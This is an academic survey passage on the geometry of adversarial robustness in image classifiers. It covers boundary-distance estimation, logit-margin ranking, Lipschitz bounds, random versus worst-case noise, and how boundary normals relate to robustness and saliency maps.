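In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) use the gradient to choose a direction but not to predict the distance to the boundary. They compute the gradient of the margin once, at x, then move against it in a straight line and use a root-finding algorithm to locate the point where the margin reaches zero. One version does this for each rival class and keeps the shortest result. A faster version does it once, for the logit margin. The resulting line ends on the boundary, so its length, t(x), is never less than ρ(x).

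Their main theorem limits how much longer it can be. For every input close enough to the boundary,

ρ(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ k × ρ(x),

where k is a constant between √2 and 2. The proof uses two facts about smooth functions. Close to the boundary, the gradient at x points almost along the normal at x′. The boundary near x′ also stays inside a thin, flat slab. A line in nearly the right direction must pass through the slab soon, and it meets the boundary before it comes out on the other side.

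The theorem covers inputs up to a certain distance from the boundary. For k ≈ 1.461, the value Brau and colleagues recommend, that distance is at least 0.135 times the ratio of the smallest gradient length to the largest second derivative, both taken over a region around the boundary. For a linear margin, the second derivative is zero, so the theorem covers every input.

An input is not ε-robust if t(x) < ε, and it is ε-robust if t(x) > 1.461ε and the theorem covers it. Coverage is hard to check because computing the largest distance the theorem covers requires knowing everywhere the gradient vanishes. Brau and colleagues instead estimate that distance from experiments. They report that attacks weaker than the resulting limit found no adversarial examples, but the guarantee is not proven because it relies on an estimate.

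The theorem also assumes a smooth margin, which ReLU networks lack. Brau and colleagues suggest treating the network as an approximation of a smooth function. But a smooth function that closely imitates a sharp bend has a very large second derivative there, so the formula would cover only a very thin layer next to the boundary. The method is most reliable for inputs that are already very fragile. The two-boundary example is consistent with this. At (0, 0), the line runs right and t = 2, which is more than 1.461 times the true distance. At (1.9, 0), t = 0.1, which is exact.

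### Ranking inputs by their logit margin

Many uses, such as choosing which images to check with a slower method, require only a ranking of images by their distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues ask whether the logit margin, which takes a single run of the network and no gradients to compute, can provide this ranking.

They call a model margin-consistent if the logit margin m and the boundary distance ρ always put inputs in the same order: ρ(x₁) ≤ ρ(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂). They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to be a perfect detector, meaning that for any ε, some threshold on m separates the inputs with ρ ≤ ε from the rest. If even one pair is in the wrong order, there is an ε for which no threshold works.

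A single linear boundary always gives margin consistency, because the distance is the margin divided by a constant. The two-boundary example lacks it, because (0.5, 0.8) has a larger margin than (1, 0), 0.75 compared with 0.5, but a smaller distance, 0.2 compared with 1. Ranking by logit margin omits the division by the gradient's length used in the linearised distance, so it works best when that length is similar for all inputs, unlike in this example, where it is either 0.5 or 4.

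Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, its counterpart with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They estimated the ℓ∞ boundary distance of all 10,000 test images with Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly replaces the boundary with its linear approximation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that FAB biases each step towards the original input, while nothing in DeepFool keeps the search close to it.

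As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had a distance above 8/255 (8 of the 255 steps in pixel brightness). On average, this share differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This supports the distances as a group but doesn't show that each one is right.

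Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two rankings. It is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 across the 32 models and was at least 0.68 for 30 of them.

The table shows selected results, with scores for detecting images within 8/255 of the boundary. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. The false-alarm rate is the share of robust images that the detector flags at the threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

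| Model and data | τ | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.49 | 82.56 | 41.44 |
| XU80, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.30 | 83.42 | 63.89 |
| DM0, XCiT transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 94.31 | 32.76 | 57.27 |
| DS0, XCiT transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 95.80 | 24.65 | 56.14 |
| AD10, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.86 | 13.26 | 51.06 |
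| DS1, XCiT transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 96.78 | 19.18 | 32.19 |
| RI1, PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 96.61 | 18.14 | 18.95 |
| RA11, PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.01 | 12.36 | 28.88 |

The 30 models other than DI0 and XU80 all have an AUROC of about 93% or more, but catching 95% of the vulnerable images still means flagging between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. That false-alarm rate is low enough for choosing which images to put through a proper attack or a formal check, which Ngnawé and colleagues suggest as one use, but too high for a system that rejects every flagged input.

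High robust accuracy doesn't ensure a good ranking. XU80 has the third-highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models but the second-lowest τ. RI1 has the lowest robust accuracy of all 32 models but a τ of 0.83.

The method also works in ℓ2, where ten CIFAR-10 models had a τ between 0.66 and 0.80. There is less evidence on transformers, networks that relate all parts of an image to one another. The three XCiT models in the table had results similar to those of the convolutional networks. On ImageNet, Ngnawé and colleagues tested five models using only 1,000 images. The four ResNets had a τ between 0.73 and 0.78, and the vision transformer had a τ of 0.63, but one transformer is too few to tell whether the architecture is responsible for the difference.

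Logit margins are not directly comparable across models. On CIFAR-10, the threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images is 1.20 for AD10 and 11.04 for a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. Each model therefore needs its own calibration against attack distances, but this does not require many images. Using 500 attacked images, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the robust accuracy of the strongly margin-consistent models over the whole test set quite accurately.

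The detector is also untested against an attacker who knows about it. Ngnawé and colleagues found that FAB's adversarial examples have very small logit margins, so the detector would flag them, but the margins are small because FAB looks for points right on the boundary, where the margin is zero. An attacker could continue past the boundary until the margin for the new class is large. Ngnawé and colleagues leave inputs crafted this way to future work.

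All these models are robust. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the distance may not be meaningful for a model with no adversarial accuracy, because all its inputs lie close to the boundary. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which classifies lung cancer from microscope slides, makes the same distinction between models with and without adversarial training. This limitation has more to do with the choice of ε than with the distance itself. At ε = 8/255, a standard model has practically no robust images to distinguish from vulnerable ones. At a much smaller ε it may have both, and ρ still separates them exactly.

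### The two weak models

Ngnawé and colleagues list the methods behind DI0 (by Ding and colleagues) and XU80 (by Xu and colleagues) among those that directly maximise the distance to the boundary, although one of their tables credits DI0 to a different group. Such training may lengthen distances without changing the logit margins to match. Two models are a small sample, though, and an ℓ2 version of DI0 has a τ of 0.66.

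The logit margin's lack of normalization explains little of its low τ. Because the network's last layer is linear, the exact distance to the boundary in feature space is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The logit margin omits this division, but including it raises τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80.

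A learned correction does better. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict the boundary distance from the features, using 5,000 training images (1,000 of them for validation) with distances obtained from attacks. This raised τ to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80, raised AUROC to 88.49% and 93.66%, and lowered the false-alarm rates to 51.13% and 33.00%. The features of these models therefore contain information about the distance that is missing from the logit margin. The correction is only partial, and it requires attacks on thousands of images first.

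Long training might cause a similar problem. When training continues well past a perfect fit to the data, the features of each class tend to collapse towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, so the margin could not be used to predict differences in their distances to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks don't collapse completely, and they think the remaining differences contain the useful information.

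### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

A margin m is L-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than L per unit of distance. A small L does not guarantee that a network is margin-consistent, but the Lipschitz property does give a lower bound on the distance ρ(x) to the boundary. Since m must fall to zero at the boundary, m(x) ≤ Lρ(x), and so ρ(x) ≥ m(x)/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this link between margin and provable robustness to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

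*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that if any perturbation of an image changes the decision, the original logit margin was at most √2 times the ℓ2 length of the change in the logits. The safe radius is therefore m(x)/(√2L) when L limits the change in the whole logit vector instead of the margin.

Under these inequalities, a large margin rules out a nearby boundary, but a small margin doesn't imply one. As Ngnawé and colleagues explain, two inputs can both satisfy the inequality even when the one with the smaller margin is farther from the boundary. In the earlier two-boundary example, the margin has L = 4, so the guaranteed distances are 0.125 at (1, 0) and about 0.19 at (0.5, 0.8). The true distances are 1 and 0.2, so both guarantees hold, but the input with the smaller guarantee is five times as far from the boundary.

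A correct ranking also needs a limit on how slowly the margin can fall. Suppose m(x) ≥ cρ(x) for some positive c. Then two inputs are certain to be ranked correctly if their distances differ by a factor of more than L/c. In the two-boundary example, c is 0.5 and L/c is 8, so this condition does not guarantee the order of a pair whose distances differ by a factor of 5.

Ngnawé and colleagues propose a two-sided condition of this kind to explain their results. They suggest that the layers before the last one act locally as an isometry, preserving distances up to one constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. In support, they found that an image's distance to the boundary correlates with the distance between its features and those of its closest adversarial example, and that this feature distance correlates with the logit margin. The hypothesis predicts both correlations,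 but these correlations don't show why adversarial training would make the layers behave this way.

### Worst-case perturbations and random noise

Even the exact ρ(x) describes only the worst direction, so random noise can be much longer than ρ(x) and still rarely cross the boundary. For example, an input with 10,000 features might lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a flat boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per feature has a length of about 0.3 × √10,000 = 30, but only its component along the boundary's normal affects whether it crosses. That component also has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it exceeds 1 (3.33 standard deviations) with a probability of about 0.0004.

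Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a general version. If the boundary is flat and at distance ρ, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius r in n dimensions, the probability of crossing is at most

½ (1 − ρ²/r²)^(n/2).

With ρ = 1, r = 30 and n = 10,000, this gives 0.002, a few times the actual value. With r = 10, it gives less than 10⁻²². For a fixed ratio of r to ρ, the probability shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Random noise is therefore a very inefficient way to test whether a model has adversarial examples.

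Sutton and colleagues compared adversarial and random perturbations on real images. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network for each pair of classes, found a successful attack on as many images as possible, and then drew 2,000 random perturbations per attacked image from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. At least one of the 2,000 changed the decision for 0.17% of test images when the radius was twice the attack's length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times (medians over several pairs of classes). For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, random perturbations at ten times the attack's length changed the decision for only 2.5% of images.

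The results support the general conclusion, but they don't fit a flat boundary. At ten times the attack's length, at least one perturbation changed the decision for 40.57% of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest point, the formula would limit that share to about 0.02%. Either the boundary bends towards the input and surrounds it on many sides, or the attack overestimated the distance, which is quite possible because Sutton and colleagues used a simple gradient-based attack. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey images of clothing with 784 pixels, the share was lower than a flat boundary would predict. At ten times the attack's length, at least one of the 2,000 perturbations should have changed the decision for about 99% of images, but the measured share was 57.43%. The length of an attack is therefore a poor predictor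 of how much noise a decision will survive.

Training with noise didn't protect networks against worst-case attacks either. Even when Sutton and colleagues added large random perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks remained about as susceptible and lost a good deal of accuracy.

Two inputs with the same ρ can also differ greatly in how many of their neighbours are unsafe. In the two-boundary example, (0, 0) and (1, 0) are both at distance 1 from the nearest boundary, but the other boundary is at distance 2 from (0, 0) and only 1 from (1, 0). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per feature changes the decision in 18% of cases at (0, 0) and in 29% at (1, 0).

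In high dimensions, two inputs can be equally far from the nearest boundary even though random noise almost never changes the decision for one and almost always changes it for the other. With a single flat boundary at distance 1 in 10,000 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 crosses the boundary with a probability of 0.0004. If the boundary is instead a cube, so that the decision changes when any feature moves by more than 1 in either direction, the distance is still 1, but the same noise crosses at least one of the 20,000 faces with a probability of 0.9998. Ngnawé and colleagues name this as a limit of their method, since ranking by boundary distance would treat both inputs as equally robust. They describe efficiently estimating average robustness around a single input as an open problem.

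## What does the direction of the boundary normal say about robustness?

Two classifiers can have the same boundary normal at the same input and still differ tenfold in robustness. If the constant in the linear example changes from −5 to −14, the margin becomes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 14, and the boundary moves towards the input (5, 0). The normal is still (0.6, 0.8), but the margin at the input falls from 10 to 1 and ρ falls from 2 to 0.2.

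Boundary-based attributions have the same limitation. BSM is (3, 4) for both constants. BIG falls from (3.6, 6.4) to (0.36, 0.64), but multiplying all the model's scores by 10 restores it to (3.6, 6.4) without moving the boundary. The same BIG attribution can therefore occur at a distance of 2 or 0.2 from the boundary.

The normal determines the direction of the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. Near a flat boundary, it also determines how much longer a perturbation in any other direction has to be.

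### The smallest perturbation is parallel to the normal

Let x′ be the nearest boundary point in ℓ2, and let the boundary be smooth there. Suppose the line from x′ to x were not perpendicular to the boundary. Some unit vector t along the boundary would then have a positive product with x − x′. Sliding x′ a small distance s along t, with a correction of order s² to stay on the boundary, would change its squared distance from x to

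ρ² − 2s t·(x − x′) + terms of order s².

For a small enough s this is less than ρ², so x′ would not be the nearest point after all. The vector x − x′ therefore has no component along the boundary. Since n points into the region of the predicted class,

x′ = x − ρn,

and the smallest perturbation is −ρn.

A perturbation can meet the boundary at a right angle without ending at the nearest boundary point. In the two-boundary example, the step from (0, 0) to (2, 0) does this, since the nearest boundary point is only 1 away. If an attack's perturbation isn't parallel to the gradient of m where it ends, it hasn't reached the nearest point of a smooth boundary, but even if it is parallel, there may still be a closer point.

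The argument also fails at corners in the boundary, which ReLU networks have. With the margin max{1 − x₁, 1 − x₂} at (0, 0), the decision changes only when both features reach 1. The nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 1), and the perturbation (1, 1) is not parallel to the normal of either flat piece. In ℓ∞, as in the linear example, the smallest perturbation need not be parallel to the normal even when the boundary is flat.

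For a flat boundary, a step of length t at an angle θ to the normal changes the distance to the boundary by t|cos θ|. The distance to the boundary along that line is therefore ρ/|cos θ|. In the linear example, this is 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33 along feature 1 and 2/0.8 = 2.5 along feature 2. A step along (0.8, −0.6) never reaches the boundary because that direction is parallel to it.

So each entry of the normal has the size ρ/ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is the distance to the boundary when only feature i may change. BSM computed on m has the same proportions, which means that for a flat boundary it ranks features by how little each would have to change on its own. The squares of the entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so

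1/ρ² = 1/ρ₁² + 1/ρ₂² + … + 1/ρ_d².

In the linear example this is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The same rule holds for any set of perpendicular subspaces that together make up the input space. (A subspace here is a set of directions in which a perturbation may go, such as all patterns of fine detail.)

### Alignment with the image

The entries of the normal don't show whether the smallest perturbation would look like anything to a person. For this, researchers have compared the direction with the image itself and with the way the data vary. Etmann and colleagues take the image. They define the alignment of an image x with a score Ψ as

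α(x) = |x·∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖,

the length of the image's component along the gradient. If the score is x·z with no constant, and its sign decides between two classes, the boundary passes through the origin and α(x) equals ρ(x). The more robust such a classifier is at x, the more its gradient has to resemble x. Etmann and colleagues propose this as the reason why saliency maps of robust networks tend to show the structures of the image more clearly.

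A constant b loosens the connection:

ρ(x) = |x·z + b| / ‖z‖ ≤ α(x) + |b|/‖z‖.

In the linear example, α is 3 and the second term is 1, so the bound is 4 and ρ is 2. Changing the constant to −14 leaves α at 3 but raises the second term to 2.8 and the bound to 5.8, while ρ falls to 0.2. The boundary can't be far away when alignment is low and the constant is small, but it can be close even when alignment is high.

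For a ReLU network, Etmann and colleagues prove that each score is the product of the image and the score's gradient, plus a remainder that comes from the network's bias terms (the constants added inside each layer). The remainder is constant within a linear region. The margin can then be written as m(x) = x·g + β, where g is its gradient at x and β is the difference of the two remainders. Dividing by the length of g gives

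linearised distance ≤ α_m(x) + |β|/‖g‖,

where α_m is the alignment with the margin. Replacing α_m with the alignment with the class score adds another error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients. In a network without bias terms, β is zero and the linearised distance equals α_m exactly. The bound inherits the faults of the linearised distance. In the two-boundary example, α_m is 0 because the input is the origin, and the bound is 2, twice the true distance.

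Etmann and colleagues measured alignment in networks they had made more robust with a gradient penalty. On ImageNet, a network's median alignment rose with its median robustness, whether they estimated robustness with any of three attacks or with the linearised distance. On MNIST it also rose, but then levelled off. Within individual networks, images with a larger linearised distance had clearly higher alignment on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. This held for every network they trained.

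Etmann and colleagues explain the ImageNet result in two parts. First, the product of the image and the unit gradient, x·g, had a median of about zero, so it was negative about as often as positive. The median of its absolute value therefore measures how widely x·g is spread across all images, and this spread can grow even if alignment and robustness are unrelated in individual images. Second, the bias terms mattered a lot in the less robust networks. The median size of x·g was about 40% of the median margin in the least robust ImageNet network and almost 100% in the most robust. They conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, so that alignment rises both because robustness rises and because the two become more closely related.

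On MNIST, the bias terms had little influence until the median linearised distance reached about 2.4. Beyond that distance, the share of x·g fell below half, and the alignment levelled off at around the same distance. This supports the decomposition well. However, the rise in the medians is weak evidence for a general law, because Etmann and colleagues used only one method of making networks robust, and that method changes the gradient directly.

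Another weakness of alignment as a measure of robustness is that it depends on where zero is. Recentring the linear example so that the input lies at the origin lowers α from 3 to 0 but leaves ρ at 2. Etmann and colleagues note that shifting or normalising pixel values changes alignment. They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability, because a black pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the product even when the classifier relies on that pixel being black.

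### Normal-aligned classifiers

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case, in which the gradient of every class score at every training image is a multiple of that image. They call such a classifier normal-aligned and prove that it minimises the training loss under two conditions. The data must be sparse, meaning that the loss on each training image can change independently of the others, and the gradients and offsets at each image must have a limited total size. An offset is the constant part of a score in the linear region around the image. They also prove that this classifier has maximal local robustness on the training data.

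The second theorem covers only training images that the classifier gets right. It concerns maximising the linearised distance at each image rather than the distance to the network's own boundary. It also assumes that, for every rival class, the difference between the two offsets divided by the length of the difference between the two gradients is at most some number λ. Without a condition of this kind, a constant classifier would be optimal, since nothing changes its decision. Walker and colleagues argue that weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, keeps offsets small enough to satisfy the condition.

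Under these assumptions, the distance is at most ‖x‖ + λ. In the proof, the distance for one rival is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where w and b are the differences in gradient and offset. The first term contributes at most ‖x‖ and the second at most λ. A classifier reaches the bound only if w is parallel to x and the offset is as large as allowed, with the sign that favours the correct class.

The classifier from Walker and colleagues' first theorem meets the first requirement but not, in general, the second, although they say it clearly meets both. Its offset ratio is always 1/‖x‖, so it reaches the bound only when λ = 1/‖x‖. For example, at the input (5, 0) with λ = 1, the bound is 6. The margin 5x₁ + 5 attains this bound, but the first theorem gives a multiple of 5x₁ + 1, which has a distance of 5.2.

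Their own construction of a normal-aligned network shows that the direction of the normal guarantees little about robustness. It scales all training images to length 1 and gives each one a hidden unit that is active only near that image. If q is the largest inner product of an image with any other training image, all the scores fall to zero, and therefore tie, at a distance of (1 − q)/2 from that image. For two images with an inner product of 0.9 and no closer neighbours, this distance is 0.05. The images are about 0.45 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be more than four times as far from each. Every gradient in this network is perfectly aligned with its image, but the offsets have the wrong sign.

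Walker and colleagues also tested alignment on tabular data, using recursive feature machines, a kernel method that learns how much weight to give each combination of features. Starting the method from the covariance of the data raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate of fixed-size attacks on correctly classified test samples fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. The gain is statistically significant but small, and it varied widely between datasets.

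One step in their argument also applies beyond sparse data. In a network without bias terms, the scores at x are the product of x and the gradients, so a gradient component perpendicular to x has no effect on them, and ordinary training at x provides no signal to remove it. This component does affect the scores when x is slightly perturbed, and penalising the change in the scores under small random noise amounts to penalising the size of the gradients.

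### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, apply a similar idea to a whole dataset. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt towards that direction without changing many decisions, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to the data.

The linear example shows the effect if feature 2 is 0 in all the data. The three margins below then agree on every data point. The distances are from the input (5, 0).

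| Margin | Normal | ρ | Distance along feature 1 | Distance along feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 5 | (1, 0) | 3.33 | 3.33 | no crossing |
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 3x₁ + 40x₂ − 5 | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.25 | 3.33 | 0.25 |

The distance in the direction in which the data vary is the same for all three. Only the distance in the other direction changes, and no test on the data would reveal the change. Researchers often use the term "image manifold" for the thin set of realistic images within the space of all possible images. Tilting leaves robustness on the manifold unchanged and reduces robustness off it.

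Tanay and Griffin measure tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two means, and its normal runs from one to the other. To measure how strong the adversarial examples of a linear classifier are, they reflect a class's mean image in the boundary and compare how far the reflection lies from the other class's mean and from the original:

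strength = arctan(distance to the other mean / distance to the original mean).

The strength is 0° when the reflection lands on the other mean and approaches 90° as the boundary approaches the original mean. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, the strength equals the angle between the boundary's normal and the nearest-centroid normal.

Without that condition, the angle alone does not determine robustness. A boundary can have exactly the nearest-centroid normal but lie nine tenths of the way from the midpoint to one mean. Its angle is then 0°, but its strength for that class is about 84°. Changing −5 to −14 has the same effect.

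For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin calculate how many decisions change when the boundary tilts. If the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of decisions. If the low-variance direction is also perpendicular to the line between the means, and the boundary passes through their midpoint, this tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to each mean.

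Some tilt away from the nearest-centroid boundary improves accuracy, because the nearest-centroid classifier is often not the most accurate one. Tanay and Griffin treat the resulting adversarial examples as a trade-off for better performance. They are most critical of boundaries that tilt further than that of the most accurate classifier. In experiments with support vector machines (linear classifiers that seek a wide gap between the classes), they found that weak regularisation let the boundary tilt along low-variance directions and overfit, while very strong regularisation returned it to the nearest-centroid boundary.

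They offer the tilt as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linearity in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels did not make the perturbations less visible. The perturbation that fooled a linear classifier on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the norm of the images. At both sizes, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. This is a fair objection to the claim that high dimension is sufficient, but it depends on the weights continuing to resemble the digits. With random weights, the relative distance to the boundary shrinks as the dimension grows, as in Daniely and Mehalel's theorem.

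*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt, both the gradient and the adversarial examples would stay within the image manifold. The paper found that training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples even closer to their projections onto the manifold. This fits the conjecture but is indirect evidence, because it concerns where the adversarial examples lie, not how the boundary came to be where it is.

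### Distances within subspaces

A more direct way to examine the normal is to measure the distance to the boundary when the perturbation must stay within a chosen subspace. For a flat boundary, this distance is ρ divided by the length of the normal's component in that subspace. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* using a version of DeepFool restricted to each subspace, so their figures are upper bounds on it.

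They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along a single direction u, and every other direction contained only random noise. A deep network classified all test samples correctly, with these distances to its boundary:

| Allowed perturbations | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 directions perpendicular to u | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
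| 3 random directions perpendicular to u | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| 3 random directions | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network builds its boundary along u and is approximately invariant in all other directions. If the boundary were flat, the two medians of 2.50 and 12.36 would put its normal about 11° away from u. The researchers point out that even a linear classifier trained on these data would show some deviation of this kind.

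The last row shows why the choice of subspace matters. The projection of the unit normal onto a random subspace of S dimensions out of D has length about √(S/D), so the distance to the boundary within that subspace is about ρ√(D/S). (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print √(S/D) for the distance, which would make it shorter than ρ.) For 3 dimensions out of 100 this is about 14, though the distance in a single random subspace can differ from that by a factor of two. Because random subspaces all give similar, large distances, measuring in them does not reveal the direction in which the network is fragile.

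For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into patterns from coarse (low frequencies) to fine (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. To test whether the data or the networks were responsible, they swapped the low and high frequencies in the images and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, which is strong evidence that the distances depend on the data and not on the architecture alone.

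In another test, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. For a network trained on these images, the boundary was far away in high-frequency directions, and accuracy on the original test images was only about 3% lower. The original network classified 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied heavily on fine detail, even though a network can be nearly as accurate without it.

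The direction of the normal can also change abruptly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built data that a network could separate either by a small gap along one direction or by an alternating pattern with wide gaps along another. The network used the alternating pattern when the small gap's size parameter was below 0.2 and switched to the small gap when it was above 0.5, so the normal turned by about a right angle while test accuracy stayed at 100%. The switch also made the network less robust. Boundaries in the middle of the wide gaps would lie 5 away from the data, while a boundary in the middle of the small gap lies at most about 1 away when that gap's size parameter is 1.

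### What separates the accounts

All these accounts divide the normal into a part that affects decisions on the data and a part that has little or no effect on them. In all of them, the second part shortens ρ with almost no loss of accuracy. The accounts differ on what the first part should resemble. For Etmann and colleagues and for Walker and colleagues, it is the image; for Tanay and Griffin, the difference between the class means; and for Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, any feature that distinguishes the classes in the training data.

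A toy problem in Tanay and Griffin's paper shows why it matters whether the boundary normal is compared with the image or with the difference between the class means. The images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is noise, and the right half is black (0) in one class and white (1) in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, which is also the nearest-centroid solution. Crossing its boundary requires turning the right half grey, a perturbation of length 35.4 for both classes. But the image's alignment with the normal is 0 for a black image and 70.7 for a white one. If the pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5 instead, the alignment would be 35.4 for both. The difference between the means is the better reference here because it doesn't depend on which pixel value is set to zero.

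The frequency experiments bear on the other disagreement, and they indicate that low variance permits a boundary to tilt but something else has to produce the tilt. Natural images contain little energy at high frequencies, so if low variance were enough, the boundary should be close to the images in those directions. On ImageNet it is far away. On CIFAR-10 it is fairly close, but the filtering test suggests that fine detail there helps to distinguish the classes, and that using it adds about three points of accuracy. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, this looks like a tilt that improves performance. The clearest evidence comes from the network trained on filtered images, which have no variance at high frequencies. A tilt in those directions would not change its decisions on the training images, yet the network's boundary hardly tilted.

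Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the network that already relied on high frequencies and continued to train it on the filtered images. Within a few epochs, it became invariant to high frequencies. This result is harder to reconcile with Walker and colleagues' argument that ordinary training can't remove a component that has no effect on the training data. A possible explanation is that a convolutional network uses the same weights for all frequencies, so training on coarse patterns also changes its response to fine ones.

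Adversarial training distinguishes less clearly between the accounts. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased the distance to the boundary most in the high frequencies, on all three datasets. The conjecture about removing tilt predicts this, but so does their own interpretation, that adversarial training hides some useful features from the network. They add that the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were concentrated in the low frequencies, so the distance increased most in directions that training had barely perturbed. Changing only a few images can move the boundary locally. After they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial versions of 100 training images, the boundary was much further from those images in the direction of the original perturbations, but it changed far less around 1,000 other images.

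A small increase in distance to the boundary in some frequencies can improve robustness more than a large increase in others. If a flat boundary is 1 away in the low frequencies and 10 away in the high ones, ρ is 0.995. Raising the second distance to 100 increases ρ by only half a percent, while raising the first to 2 almost doubles it. On ImageNet, the boundary was already distant in the high frequencies before adversarial training, so most of the gain in ρ probably came from the smaller increase in the low frequencies.

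## Why do gradients in robust models point along nearby boundary normals?

A saliency map needs only the gradient at the input, whereas BSM needs a computationally intensive search for the nearest boundary point. If the gradients at the two points were nearly the same, the search would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues argue that this is roughly true of robust networks. They support this with a short proposition and measurements on ResNet50s. The measurements show closer agreement in robust networks, but the proposition explains less of this agreement than it seems to.

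### Proposition 1

The proposition relies on a definition of a stable attribution. An attribution method g is (λ, δ)-locally robust at an input x if

‖g(z) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖z − x‖ for every z within a distance δ of x.

Here λ limits how much the attribution changes per unit of distance, and δ is the radius within which the limit holds. In the linear example, the saliency map is (3, 4) everywhere, so it is (0, δ)-locally robust for every δ.

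Now suppose that the saliency map SM is (λ, δ)-locally robust at x, that the nearest boundary point x′ lies within δ of x, and that n is the normal of the boundary at x′. Proposition 1 states that

‖n − SM(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ = λρ(x).

In their proof, Wang and colleagues set n equal to ∇f_c(x′), the gradient of the class score at the nearest boundary point x′. Since x′ lies within δ of x, they can substitute z = x′ into the definition, and the inequality follows.

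Setting n equal to ∇f_c(x′) causes a problem, because a unit normal has length 1 and this gradient can have any length. In the linear example λ is 0, so the saliency map should equal the normal, yet (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) are 4 apart. What the proof actually establishes is

‖BSM(x) − SM(x)‖ ≤ λρ(x).

This is just the definition applied to one point, and it holds equally for any other point within δ. It's still useful because it shows that the saliency map can replace BSM if the gradient stays steady all the way to the boundary.

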